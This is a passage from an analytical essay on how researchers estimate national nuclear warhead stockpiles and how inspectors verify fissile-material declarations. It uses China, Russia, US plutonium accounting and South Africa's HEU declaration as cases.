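Some of these estimates are fairly solid. Six submarines with 12 tubes each give 72 missiles, and the figure of 28 DF-41 launchers comes from counting garages. The DF-26 estimate is much weaker. Its 300 launchers match a Pentagon number, which rose by 50 in a year and may include launchers for bases that China has not finished. Crews may also be able to swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one on the same missile. The researchers assumed that one-third of the launchers have nuclear warheads. If every launcher had one, China's total would be 820 warheads, and if only one in six did, it would be 570.

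The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed assumption | China's total |
|---|---|
| None | 620 |
| All DF-26 launchers are nuclear | 820 |
| One warhead for every new silo | 790 |
| Two warheads on each DF-31A and DF-31AG | 724 |
| One warhead on each DF-41 instead of three | 564 |
| No warheads yet for the new silos | 470 |

These alternatives are all plausible. General Cotton suggested to Congress in 2023 that the DF-31A could carry several warheads, although the US Air Force's intelligence centre had credited it with one in 2020. The researchers kept their estimate at one, because carrying several would require a smaller warhead and shorten the missile's range. They also don't know whether every DF-41 carries three. Satellite photographs of the launchers would look much the same in all six cases.

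The silo estimate deserves the most suspicion. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading. They still assign 150 warheads to the silos because, they say, they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's total of more than 600 from the forces they can see unless they give the silos up to 160. About a quarter of their estimate is therefore included largely to match an official number.

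Finally, researchers check their estimate against the country's stock of fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated in 2023 that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. That is enough plutonium for 620 warheads with 4.7 kg each, which is a plausible amount. But Kristensen and colleagues think the two stocks could support about 1,000 warheads, so this check cannot rule out any total in the table above.

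### Why fissile material gives a ceiling

The arithmetic behind this check is simple. If a state has $M$ kilograms of plutonium and each warhead needs $m$ kilograms, it can make at most

$$N_{\max} = \frac{M}{m}$$

warheads. A state will usually have fewer, because it uses up some material in tests, keeps some in reserve, and has little reason to build warheads that no missile or aircraft can deliver.

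Israel probably has fewer warheads than its plutonium would allow. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads but has built only about 90. They base the lower figure on the number of missiles and aircraft that could carry warheads and on US intelligence estimates, which SIPRI describes as leaked. SIPRI notes that claims of 200 to 400 warheads are common and attributes them to the assumption that Israel has turned all its material into weapons. Even under that assumption, the plutonium estimate by Kristensen and colleagues allows at most 200 warheads, which is the bottom of that range and half the top.

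The estimate of 90 warheads is still unproven, because nobody outside Israel can check the leaked estimates and Israel could have stored extra warheads without building extra missiles. But an estimate of 200 would require evidence that Israel used nearly all the plutonium it made, and the size of the stock doesn't show how much was used.

North Korea similarly has enough material for at least 90 warheads but has assembled perhaps 60. In 2021 SIPRI considered an estimate of 60 inflated and thought North Korea could produce fewer than 50. The higher estimate could reflect five years of further production or better information about what North Korea already had.

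An upper limit based on a country's nuclear materials is most useful for checking very large claims. In 2011 a study led by Phillip Karber of Georgetown University suggested that China might be hiding as many as 3,000 warheads in a vast network of tunnels. Kristensen replied in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* that this many thermonuclear warheads would require 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium. China had roughly 1.8 tonnes, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. Its highly enriched uranium would have been enough for 640 to 1,060, and it probably made only enough tritium, a gas that thermonuclear weapons need, to maintain about 300. His own estimate at the time was 240 warheads.

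Other calculations gave different ceilings, but none came near 3,000. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, stated that 1.8 tonnes could make 450 crude warheads or about twice as many advanced ones. Zhang argued in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that China had a few hundred weapons and had dug the tunnels to protect them from a first strike. That seems a better explanation, since a state with a small arsenal has more reason to fear losing it in one attack.

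In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis describes how he and a colleague, Gregory Kulacki, traced the claim back. Karber had cited Chinese blog posts, which drew on an essay under the name of a student in Singapore. The essay copied an anonymous post from a mid-1990s internet bulletin board, and that post relied on another user's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the article. Its figures closely resembled those in a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn, as one of the Chinese bloggers Karber cited had noticed. The figures looked like leaked Chinese information but apparently came from an old American estimate.

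The plutonium argument settled the dispute over 3,000 warheads, a tenfold exaggeration, but it could not have distinguished 240 warheads from 500. In 2011 Kristensen estimated that China had enough plutonium for at most 450 to 600 warheads. His team now estimates that China has 620, even though the Pentagon believes that China has made no large quantities of plutonium for weapons since the early 1990s. The two figures are compatible only because the estimate of China's plutonium has since risen by about 60 per cent, from 1.8 to 2.9 tonnes. Outsiders have to reconstruct past production from incomplete evidence, so the upper limit is itself uncertain.

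### The record against official disclosures

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state that has declared totals exact enough to calculate a percentage error. In May 2010, the Obama administration announced a stockpile of 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. Kristensen reported in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that this was 87 away from his team's February 2009 estimate. Some of that 1.7 per cent error may reflect real changes in the seven months between the two dates. In 2014, the government declared 4,804 warheads for September 2013, and Kristensen acknowledged in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that the latest estimate, 4,650, had been 154 too low, or 3.2 per cent.

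Both results are impressive for outsiders, but American officials had given large hints in each case. In 2004 the government announced it would cut the 2001 stockpile nearly in half by 2012, and it reached that goal in December 2007. Half of the 2001 stockpile of 10,526 warheads is 5,263, which is within 3 per cent of the number declared for 2009. Anyone who knew roughly how many weapons the country had in 2001 could have come close to the 2009 figure by halving that number.

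The 2014 estimate depended partly on an email from Donald Cook, a senior NNSA official, who wrote in February 2013 that the stockpile had shrunk by "approximately 85%" since 1967. The stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, so a cut of exactly 85 per cent would leave 4,688. But a rounded 85 could mean anything from 84.5 to 85.5 per cent, or between about 4,530 and 4,845 warheads. The true number was in that range, so Cook's percentage was right and the researchers' error was no larger than the uncertainty from rounding.

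The March 2018 disclosure of 3,822 warheads as of September 2017 was a weaker test of the method. The government had already released several earlier totals, so an estimator could start from the latest one and adjust for a few years of retirements. An accurate estimate would therefore have shown little about how well the method works without official totals.

In 2007 Britain promised to reduce its "operationally available" warheads to fewer than 160. Kristensen pointed out in May 2010 that this wording implied a limited number of others. Later that year the government gave a ceiling of 225 for the whole stockpile, which left room for roughly 65 more. He had read the wording correctly, but researchers can't calculate a percentage error from a ceiling because it doesn't give the actual number of warheads.

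Researchers have been less accurate about retired American warheads, about which officials have revealed less. They estimated that there were 1,477 in January 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. That was 26 per cent below the official figure from sixteen months earlier, and dismantlement alone probably can't explain so wide a gap.

A correct total also doesn't show that the estimate for each category is right. If researchers counted 100 too many warheads on submarines and 100 too few in reserve, their total would still match the declared one. Such errors matter more to an inspector who wants to know what to expect at a particular base than to a newspaper reader.

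For these reasons, we can infer little about the accuracy of estimates for China from the American error rate. If the same 3 per cent error applied, China's stockpile would be between about 600 and 640, but the plausible changes of assumption in the earlier table moved the estimate between 470 and 820. American officials have told researchers how much their stockpile shrank, how many warheads the missiles carry and when old types retire, which can't be learned from satellite images. Chinese officials have not given researchers this information about their own arsenal.

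Errors do seem to be larger for closed states. In the 2000s the Federation of American Scientists announced that China's stockpile appeared to be about 200 warheads, half as many as previously thought. China has never declared a total, so it is hard to say whether the correction was accurate. In 2011 Kristensen judged that "no vast warhead expansion is in sight", but China began building its three silo fields in 2020. His count of existing warheads may have been about right, but the size of a country's arsenal is a poor guide to what it will decide to build.

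### How independent are the estimates?

The federation's recent totals for China have closely matched the Pentagon's. The Pentagon reported more than 500 Chinese warheads in 2023, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) put the stockpile at roughly 500 the following January. The Pentagon raised its figure to more than 600 in December 2024, and *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated approximately 600 in March. As the silo line shows, the researchers reached their numbers partly by working backwards from the official total, much as they did in 2026 with Russia's tactical weapons. The match is therefore not just the agreement expected from two groups watching the same country.

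An official mistake can therefore reappear in the unofficial count. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a record of underestimating China's growth, and quotes General Cotton's admission in 2025 that China "has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Cotton overstates this, given how high the forecasts of 1984 and 1999 were. But if the current official figure is too low, the federation's probably is too, and agreement between the two would not reveal the error.

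Agreement between official and independent figures can also seem like stronger confirmation than it is when the independent figure relies partly on official information. In 2012 General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, put China's arsenal at several hundred warheads. He was rejecting higher estimates, including one of 1,600 to 1,800 from Victor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces. Kristensen, in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*, was pleased that Kehler's remark fitted his own figure of 240. But he also explained that this figure drew in part on statements from American intelligence, so Kehler was to some extent agreeing with earlier information from his own government.

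The researchers do check official claims, though. The Pentagon credits China with 550 ICBM launchers, but the researchers count 475. When the Pentagon suggested in 2022 that another missile, the DF-17, might carry nuclear warheads, the researchers looked for supporting evidence and found none, and the Pentagon dropped the suggestion from later reports. The researchers' work is probably closer to an informed review of official claims, with some evidence of their own, than to a separate measurement.

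SIPRI's figures are not independent of the Notebook's. Its 2026 tables summarise the Notebook, and the same two people wrote them. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) gives the same world totals, 9,745 stockpiled warheads and 12,187 altogether, but the federation's team contributes to that publication too, so all three sources give a single estimate.

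There is one apparent disagreement. SIPRI says that 4,012 warheads were deployed in January 2026, and the federation's overview says 3,912. The difference is about 100 American bombs at air bases in Europe, which the federation lists in a separate column as "nonstrategic", its word for shorter-range weapons. With the bombs included, the totals are identical. (The federation's table also shows no deployed Indian warheads but includes 12 in its world total, the same 12 that SIPRI attributes to India. This looks like a slip in one row.)

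### Do the researchers undercount Russia?

The most detailed attack on the federation's work is *How Many Nuclear Weapons Does Russia Have?* (Schneider, 2023), in which Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy argues that the federation consistently underestimates Russian forces. Most of his case concerns how many warheads Russia's missiles can carry. He writes that the federation based most of its warhead counts per missile on data that Moscow supplied for the START treaty in 1990, or on an update more than 15 years old, although Russia has since replaced almost all of its missiles. According to Russian press reports, the new missiles can carry two or three times as many warheads. He estimates that the federation allowed for about 400 extra warheads on Russian missiles, and that the real potential could be up to 2,000 higher.

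He also objects that the federation assumed Russia was obeying New START's limit even though American inspectors had not visited for more than three years. He fairly complains that totals such as 5,889 make the estimates look more exact than they are.

The argument about capacity is weaker than it appears. If a missile that could carry six warheads carries three, Russia can fill the empty places only if it has three more warheads. Taking them from storage would raise the number deployed but leave the stockpile the same. Kristensen and colleagues themselves think Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent in this way. They expect loading to take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for ICBMs. Schneider concedes that open sources don't allow exact calculations of how many warheads Russia could add.

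Strategic Command's 2026 figures, if accepted, suggest that the federation's researchers were closer than Schneider. The figure for long-range weapons matches the federation's count. The total was 7 per cent, or roughly 300 warheads, above the researchers' previous estimate, so they had apparently undercounted, but in tactical weapons rather than the long-range missiles that Schneider emphasised. He had suggested that Russia's arsenal might be twice as large as those of the United States, Britain and France combined. Strategic Command's total is about 9 per cent larger than those three arsenals combined.

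Schneider also raises the question of motive. Kristensen has advocated cutting the American arsenal to 500 weapons, and low estimates of Russian strength would make that look safer. The National Institute for Public Policy wants a stronger American arsenal, so it has the opposite incentive. These motives are a reason to check the numbers, but they don't show which way the numbers are wrong. Another critic concluded that the federation's estimates made Russia look twice as strong as it was, which would be odd if the federation were shading them to make Russia look weak.

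### Or overcount its tactical weapons?

Igor Sutyagin, a former Soviet air-defence officer who worked at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research group in London, estimated in *Atomic Accounting* (2012) that Russia had 860 to 1,040 tactical warheads assigned to its forces. The Nuclear Notebook and SIPRI both put the number at about 2,000 at the time.

| Branch | Nuclear Notebook, 2012 | Sutyagin, 2012 |
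|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | about 170 | 128–210 |
| Navy | about 700 | 330 |
| Air force | about 730 | 334 |
| Air and missile defence | 300–400 | 68–166 |
| Total | about 2,000 | 860–1,040 |

Sutyagin's method starts from military units instead of launchers. He argues that Russia gives each air regiment, ship or missile brigade enough warheads for its nuclear tasks, and that the number stays the same if the unit receives a few more aircraft. He used past practice to work out how many warheads each kind of unit is allocated, then multiplied by the number of units. This avoids guessing what share of dual-use launchers is nuclear, but he inferred the allocations from open sources.

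His criticism of the older method is persuasive. To estimate warheads for air defence, the Notebook had taken a figure from the early 1990s and cut it by 60 per cent because Russian officials said they had made that cut. It then lowered the result from 1,100–1,200 to 300–400 because old systems had been retired. Any error in the first figure carried through to the last. Four estimates of Russia's tactical stockpile from the early 1990s differed by as much as 10,000 warheads, so the starting error could have been very large.

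Sutyagin tested his method by applying it to earlier years. It gave about 13,000 tactical warheads for 1991 and 3,300 for 2005, a fall of 75 per cent, which matches the reduction Russian officials had stated. But this tests only the percentage decline, not the number of warheads, since estimates twice as large, 26,000 and 6,600, would have matched equally well.

Much of the disagreement also disappears once reserves are counted. Besides the roughly 1,000 assigned warheads, Sutyagin thought Russia had about 900 in reserve that were not awaiting dismantlement. His total of about 1,900 was close to the 2,000 that the Notebook described as assigned. The two sides disagreed more about how many warheads had a unit ready to fire them than about how many usable warheads existed. If Russia had declared 1,000 tactical warheads in 2012, the declaration could have been complete under a treaty that covered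 only assigned warheads, but missing almost half the weapons under one that also covered the reserve.

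## Checking a declaration against nuclear material and physical traces

A state that hides warheads also has to hide the fissile material inside them. If Russia left 200 warheads off its declaration, it would have to hide about 800 kg of plutonium, at 4 kg a warhead. It could only have made that plutonium by running reactors and separating it from the spent fuel. Inspectors who knew how much plutonium Russia had ever produced, and could account for the rest of it, would find about 800 kg missing even if they never found the warheads.

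Searching for warheads is much less promising. Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, lists their small size first among the reasons people give for thinking disarmament can't be verified. A few kilograms of plutonium are no easier to find, but producing them takes large plants that run for years and leave behind waste, radioactive structures and operating records. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, calls fissile material by far the hardest and most expensive part of a weapon to make.

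Measurement error can hide missing material. If inspectors can estimate Russia's past production only to within a few tonnes, they can't tell whether 800 kg is missing.

### Why the books do not balance

Staff at a nuclear plant account for plutonium much as a bank accounts for cash. They measure what is there at the start of a period, what comes in, what goes out and what is left at the end. They then calculate the *material unaccounted for* (MUF), which is the difference between the amount that should be present according to the books and the amount they measure:

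$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If staff find only 570 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in pipes or have left in the waste. It may also never have existed, if the instruments at the entrance read slightly high.

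The IAEA compares such gaps with a *significant quantity*, its estimate of the material a state would need to make a first nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. A skilled weapons state can use less plutonium, so this section uses 4 kg for a warhead in an established arsenal.

If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel, and its yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, that error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody takes anything, the measured MUF will differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

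Inspectors therefore need an alarm threshold. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, they have to set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. The table gives the chance that the measured MUF will exceed this threshold after a real loss.

| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
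| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Taking enough plutonium for one bomb barely changes the chance of an alarm. The loss has to reach about 260 kg for a 95 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold to 8 kg, but a plant that had lost nothing would then set off the alarm in about 46 years out of 100, and inspectors would soon learn to ignore it.

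More frequent balances help inspectors detect a sudden theft. In one month the plant would handle about 667 kg, with a standard error of 6.7 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But a thief who took 2 kg a month would still have 24 kg by the end of the year. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error for the year falls to about 23 kg. If they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kg again.

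Accounting is still useful despite these limits. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argues that it remains the foundation of IAEA safeguards, even though the crises over Iraq, North Korea and Iran have drawn attention to undeclared plants. It works well where quantities are small or where staff can weigh and count solid items, and worst at plants that process tonnes of material as liquids and powders.

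### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors try to make up for weak accounting by controlling the ways out of a plant. Thick walls and heavy casks limit the routes material can take, and cameras record what moves along them. A seal on a container shows whether someone has opened it since the last visit. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, a US government laboratory, a former IAEA inspector describes electronic seals that also record when someone opened them.

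These devices can catch a theft far too small for the balance to reveal. They also save work. If a vault holds 10 tonnes of plutonium and its seals are intact, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of making a new one with new errors. When an annual check in Iran found more enriched uranium than the operators had estimated, diplomats blamed faulty estimates, and nearly all the material at the plant was under seals or cameras, according to International Business Times' *Iran understates uranium stocks to IAEA*.

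But a camera provides no evidence of what happened before inspectors installed it, or at a site they do not know about. All nine nuclear-armed states made weapons material without international inspectors watching. To check a baseline declaration, the first full declaration under an agreement, inspectors would have to reconstruct decades of production.

### The American plutonium account

In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the U.S. government had made, acquired, used and lost since 1944. The department extended the account to September 2009 in *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012).

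| Tonnes of plutonium | To September 1994 | To September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used in war and nuclear tests | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Discarded as waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Decay, use in reactors and transfers | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Stock that should remain | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Stock on the books | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

(The expected stock includes a 0.1-tonne adjustment for rounding and classified transactions.)

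The United States calls material unaccounted for an *inventory difference*. In 1996 it reported an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes of plutonium, about 2.5 per cent of all the plutonium the government had produced or acquired. The 2.4 tonnes still unaccounted for in 2009 would be enough for 600 warheads at 4 kg each, nearly as many as China is thought to have.

Most of this plutonium is probably in waste. Rocky Flats, a factory in Colorado that made plutonium parts for weapons, recorded 332 kg in the waste it sent to Idaho between 1954 and 1970. Analysts at the two sites later put the amount at 1,101 kg. They raised the figure for 1960 alone from 4.4 to 70.3 kg, because the instruments of the time could not properly measure the contents of a waste drum. The correction would explain 769 kg of the roughly 900 kg still missing at Rocky Flats if the department entered it in its balance. Workers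 found another 0.4 tonnes while emptying closed buildings at Rocky Flats and at Hanford, the site in Washington State with the country's first production reactors.

The department also estimates that its waste contains 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, 1.9 tonnes more than the balance records as discarded. That would cover most of the gap, but the department warns that its waste figures are very uncertain. Alvarez (2010), in *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*, used data on the contents of the waste to make a preliminary estimate of about 12.7 tonnes. If Alvarez is right, the waste contains 4.9 tonnes more than the balance records, twice the amount missing. The United States would then have produced more plutonium than it has recorded, or lost track of some in another part of the account.

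This does not look like deceit. The government published the gap voluntarily and later published evidence that its waste records had been wrong. Even with its original records, its own staff and no inspector to mislead, it could not account for 2.4 tonnes. A treaty partner who treated every gap as proof of cheating would have had to accuse the United States of hiding 600 warheads. But a state that had actually hidden that many could cite the American account to argue that such gaps are normal.

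### Reading a reactor's history from its graphite

Operating records can be inaccurate or deliberately falsified. Fetter thought that people who knew a plant well could invent a consistent history for it, especially if the original records were computer files. For instance, a state could hide the plutonium in fuel it had removed from a reactor by claiming that it had never refuelled the reactor. North Korea's declaration had already raised this suspicion by 1993.

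Fetter therefore proposed *nuclear archaeology*, which means reconstructing past production from physical traces and operating records. In a reactor, splitting a uranium-235 atom releases an average of about 2.4 neutrons. One splits another atom, and about one turns a uranium-238 atom into plutonium. A few of the rest hit permanent parts of the core, such as its graphite blocks or steel supports, and make some of the atoms there radioactive. The more plutonium the reactor has produced, the more of these radioactive atoms its structure contains.

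For a long-lived radioactive product and a moderate exposure, the relationship is simple:

$$\frac{N_y}{N_x} \approx \sigma_x \Phi$$

Here $N_x$ is the initial number of atoms of a stable isotope, $N_y$ is the number that have become radioactive, $\sigma_x$ measures how readily the isotope absorbs a neutron, and $\Phi$ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. Graphite contains traces of calcium, and for calcium-40 $\sigma_x$ is $0.41 \times 10^{-24}$ cm². A production reactor might reach a $\Phi$ of $10^{22}$ after running for decades, by which point about 4 in every 1,000 calcium-40 atoms would have become calcium-41. After a single production cycle, the proportion would be about 4 in 100,000. If an operator declared only half of a reactor's real output, the graphite would contain about twice as much calcium-41 as the declaration implied.

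Fetter wanted isotopes that last at least 100 years, do not occur in nature in significant amounts, do not escape as gas and could not have come from leaking fuel. He found only ten, and preferred calcium-41 and two nickel isotopes. Carbon-14 is a poor choice because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as from carbon, and 8 parts per million of nitrogen in the graphite produce as much of it as all the carbon does. Later researchers developed a related technique, the graphite isotope ratio method, which compares isotopes of the same impurity so that analysts don't need to know how much of it was there originally.

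Inspectors would take samples at several dozen points and use a computer model of the core to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had produced. Fetter estimated that they could measure the isotopes to within a few per cent, but that uncertainties in the model, the reactor's design and its operating record would limit the accuracy for total plutonium to about 10 per cent. He admitted that this might seem optimistic. It also assumes that the state has provided complete and genuine records, so the physical check partly depends on the documents it is supposed to test.

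Inspectors also can't always tell what the neutrons produced. Some reactors, mainly those that use heavy water, have made both plutonium and tritium. The same neutron exposure could have produced a lot of plutonium and little tritium, or the reverse.

An error of 5 or 10 per cent matters more in a larger programme. If a small reactor has made 50 kg of plutonium, a 10 per cent error is 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. If a state has made 100 tonnes, a 5 per cent error is 5 tonnes, enough for about 1,250 warheads at 4 kg each, which is more than the estimated stockpiles of China, France and the United Kingdom combined. If production were spread over ten similar reactors with independent errors of 10 per cent, the error in the total would be only about 3 per cent, but a mistake in a model that inspectors used for all ten would not cancel out.

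### Reading an enrichment plant's history from its leftovers

Uranium needs a different test. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, which is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and leftovers with less, called *tails*. The quantity of tails alone cannot show what the plant produced, because one tonne of tails containing 0.2 per cent uranium-235 could come from making either 220 kg of ordinary reactor fuel or 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

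Fetter proposed using uranium-234, a rare isotope even lighter than uranium-235, as a clue to what a plant had produced. Making weapons-grade uranium takes a longer series of enrichment stages than making reactor fuel, and the longer series leaves slightly less uranium-234 in the tails. Fetter calculated that the tails would contain 7.19 parts per million of uranium-234 if the plant made fuel enriched to 3 per cent, and 6.41 if it made uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

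Instruments can easily detect that 11 per cent difference. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can also vary by more than 10 per cent, so inspectors would need samples of the original ore or of the enriched product. A plant that made reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium at the same time would also leave tails with an intermediate value, which would fit several production histories.

A cheater could hide the incriminating tails, though this would be hard for a large programme. By Fetter's ratio, making 10 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium leaves about 1,800 tonnes of tails. But making one significant quantity leaves only about 5 tonnes, and a large American storage tank would hold the tails from nearly two significant quantities. Inspectors can make hiding tails riskier by measuring how much of the uranium has decayed since enrichment, which dates each batch. If a plant supposedly ran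 throughout 1985 but has no tails from that year, inspectors can ask its operators to explain the gap.

Some researchers now propose combining all this evidence statistically. They would simulate many possible histories of a whole programme, calculate what each would have left in the reactors, waste and stocks, and discard those that do not match the measurements. A cheater would then have to make several kinds of evidence consistent with the same false history. The researchers' hypothetical example shows how the method could expose such a history, but not how large its errors would be in a real country.

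All these techniques are better at testing whether a declaration is correct than whether it is complete. The graphite in a declared reactor may show that the state understated that reactor's output, but it won't reveal a second reactor that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors might still find a clue in records of uranium mining and processing if the secret reactor used uranium from a declared mine.

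### South Africa's declaration

South Africa is the best test of these methods on a real weapons programme. It built its own bombs, dismantled them and then let inspectors examine almost everything. It made all its highly enriched uranium (HEU) at one pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, starting in January 1978. When the government decided in November 1989 to end the programme, it had six simple bombs and the uranium for a seventh. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk gave the written order to dismantle them. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Its weapons makers returned the last of the melted-down uranium to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September, and the country signed a safeguards agreement ten days later.

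On 30 October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA a baseline declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. The declaration included a large stock of HEU that inspectors had never seen but, as the Belfer Center points out, did not mention the weapons programme. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, defended the omission by arguing that the treaty applies only from the day a state joins. Legally, he seems to have been right. The declaration could therefore account for all the material without saying why it had been produced.

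The quantity of South Africa's highly enriched uranium (HEU) is still secret. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, Albright (2015) estimates that the plant made about 990 kg of HEU, enriched to an average of 68 per cent, and that South Africa had more than 800 kg when it joined the treaty. Seven bomb cores had contained 385 kg, or 55 kg each.

The IAEA's member states asked it to verify that the declaration was complete. Its inspectors measured the declared uranium, visited every place they asked to see and took environmental samples. To find out whether South Africa had kept some HEU back, they also had to work out how much the pilot plant had ever made. They compared the uranium-235 that had gone into the plant with the uranium-235 that had come out:

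$$F x_F = H x_H + L x_L + T x_T$$

$F$ is the quantity of natural uranium fed in, $H$, $L$ and $T$ are the quantities of HEU, low-enriched uranium and tails, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that the sums did not balance for either the pilot plant or a larger plant that made reactor fuel.

The Atomic Energy Corporation had measured its HEU carefully but paid little attention to the tails, because they were worth almost nothing. It had about 371 tonnes of them in cylinders, which it had filled in layers of varying composition and never mixed. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives the corporation's figure for their average uranium-235 content as 0.456 per cent, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Across 371 tonnes, that standard error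 amounts to 263 kg of uranium-235.

The declared stock was smaller than the balance implied. South African officials said that two standard errors, 526 kg, was more than five times the discrepancy. From this, Cochran calculated that the gap was about 88 to 105 kg of uranium-235. That was well under half of one standard error, so it was not statistically significant. But each South African bomb contained roughly 48 kg of uranium-235, so the gap was enough for about two more bombs, and an error of 526 kg could have hidden enough for eleven.

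### How openness closed most of the gap

Recalculating from the same figures would not have settled the matter, so inspectors needed evidence that did not depend on the tails. The South Africans first supplied the pilot plant's operating records. When the IAEA asked for more, they added accounting records, data on electricity use since 1980 and the corporation's own calculations of missing material.

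The inspectors were also lucky that South Africa had kept its records for about fifteen years, since safeguards agreements require only five. One inspector interviewed by PNNL recalls recreating the plant's whole operating history on hand calculators. The team took samples of the documents to the FBI and other agencies abroad, which dated the paper and ink and all got the same result. The inspector had never doubted the records, because the people who wrote them had personal quirks that would have been hard to fake for fifteen years.

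The team used these records to re-examine particular periods of operation and shutdown and correct the uranium balance, which greatly reduced the discrepancy. It also calculated how much HEU the plant could have made, based on when it was running, how many stages were working and how much uranium was lost in chemical reactions peculiar to its design. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that it was "reasonable" to consider both the balance and the plant's capacity consistent with the declaration. The investigation had taken 21 months. The team left the fuel plant's discrepancy for later because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

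Outside estimates fit this conclusion. Albright's 990 kg of HEU would contain about 673 kg of uranium-235. Twenty-one years earlier, Cochran had estimated that South Africa declared between 647 and 664 kg. The two estimates may share some South African information, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks, but neither shows an obvious discrepancy large enough to suggest a hidden arsenal.

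The amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU) South Africa had made also pointed to a weapons programme. In March 1993, de Klerk announced that the country had built bombs and destroyed them. Another inspector in the PNNL interviews was relieved, because the IAEA would otherwise have had to say so itself. The inspector reasoned that nobody makes that much HEU just to fuel one research reactor. Visits to suspicious sites had revealed less. In 1992 the team went to a military range in the Kalahari desert, looked at a metal shed with a large concrete ramp inside, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had never tested a bomb, but it had dug two shafts at the site for that purpose, which the 1992 report does not mention.

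After the announcement, inspectors also checked the history of the bombs. South Africa had made this much harder by destroying most of the secret documents, a job it finished the day before de Klerk spoke. The inspectors traced the HEU from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the weapons makers and back, and matched serial numbers on surviving parts to logbooks. But they found no records of how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used, or of the dismantling of the first device. South Africa also refused to identify its foreign suppliers, so the inspectors could not check its uranium imports against shipping documents and had to rely on other records and on samples.

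Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, judges that everything South Africa declared about its weapons was true as far as anyone could determine. He was the weapons engineer on the IAEA team, so he is partly judging his own work. He is also blunt about what went wrong, and his first lesson for future inspectors is not to let anyone destroy evidence before they have analysed it thoroughly. In the late 1990s the IAEA itself lost its files on the daily work in South Africa. When some of them turned up in 2008, staff shredded them, so no one today could fully repeat the check.

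South Africa's openness probably mattered as much as any single document. Stumpf describes its invitation to inspectors as "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". A state with a hidden stock would have taken a serious risk by making that offer and handing over fifteen years of detailed records. South Africa could still have hidden material, but its cooperation makes an innocent explanation for a gap of 100 kg far more believable than if it had turned inspectors away.

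Even so, the last of the accounting took another two decades. Small amounts of uranium were spread across thousands of waste drums, and inspectors struggled to reach the back rows to take a proper random sample. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, and work on some of the HEU waste continued until 2012. According to Albright, the new measurements slightly increased the declared stock, so South Africa's original figure had been a little too low despite its cooperation.

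All this effort went into checking about one tonne of HEU from a single plant. A 1 per cent error in Mikhailov's figure of 1,200 tonnes for Russia would be 12 tonnes, about twelve times as much as South Africa ever made.

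## False declarations and how they were found out

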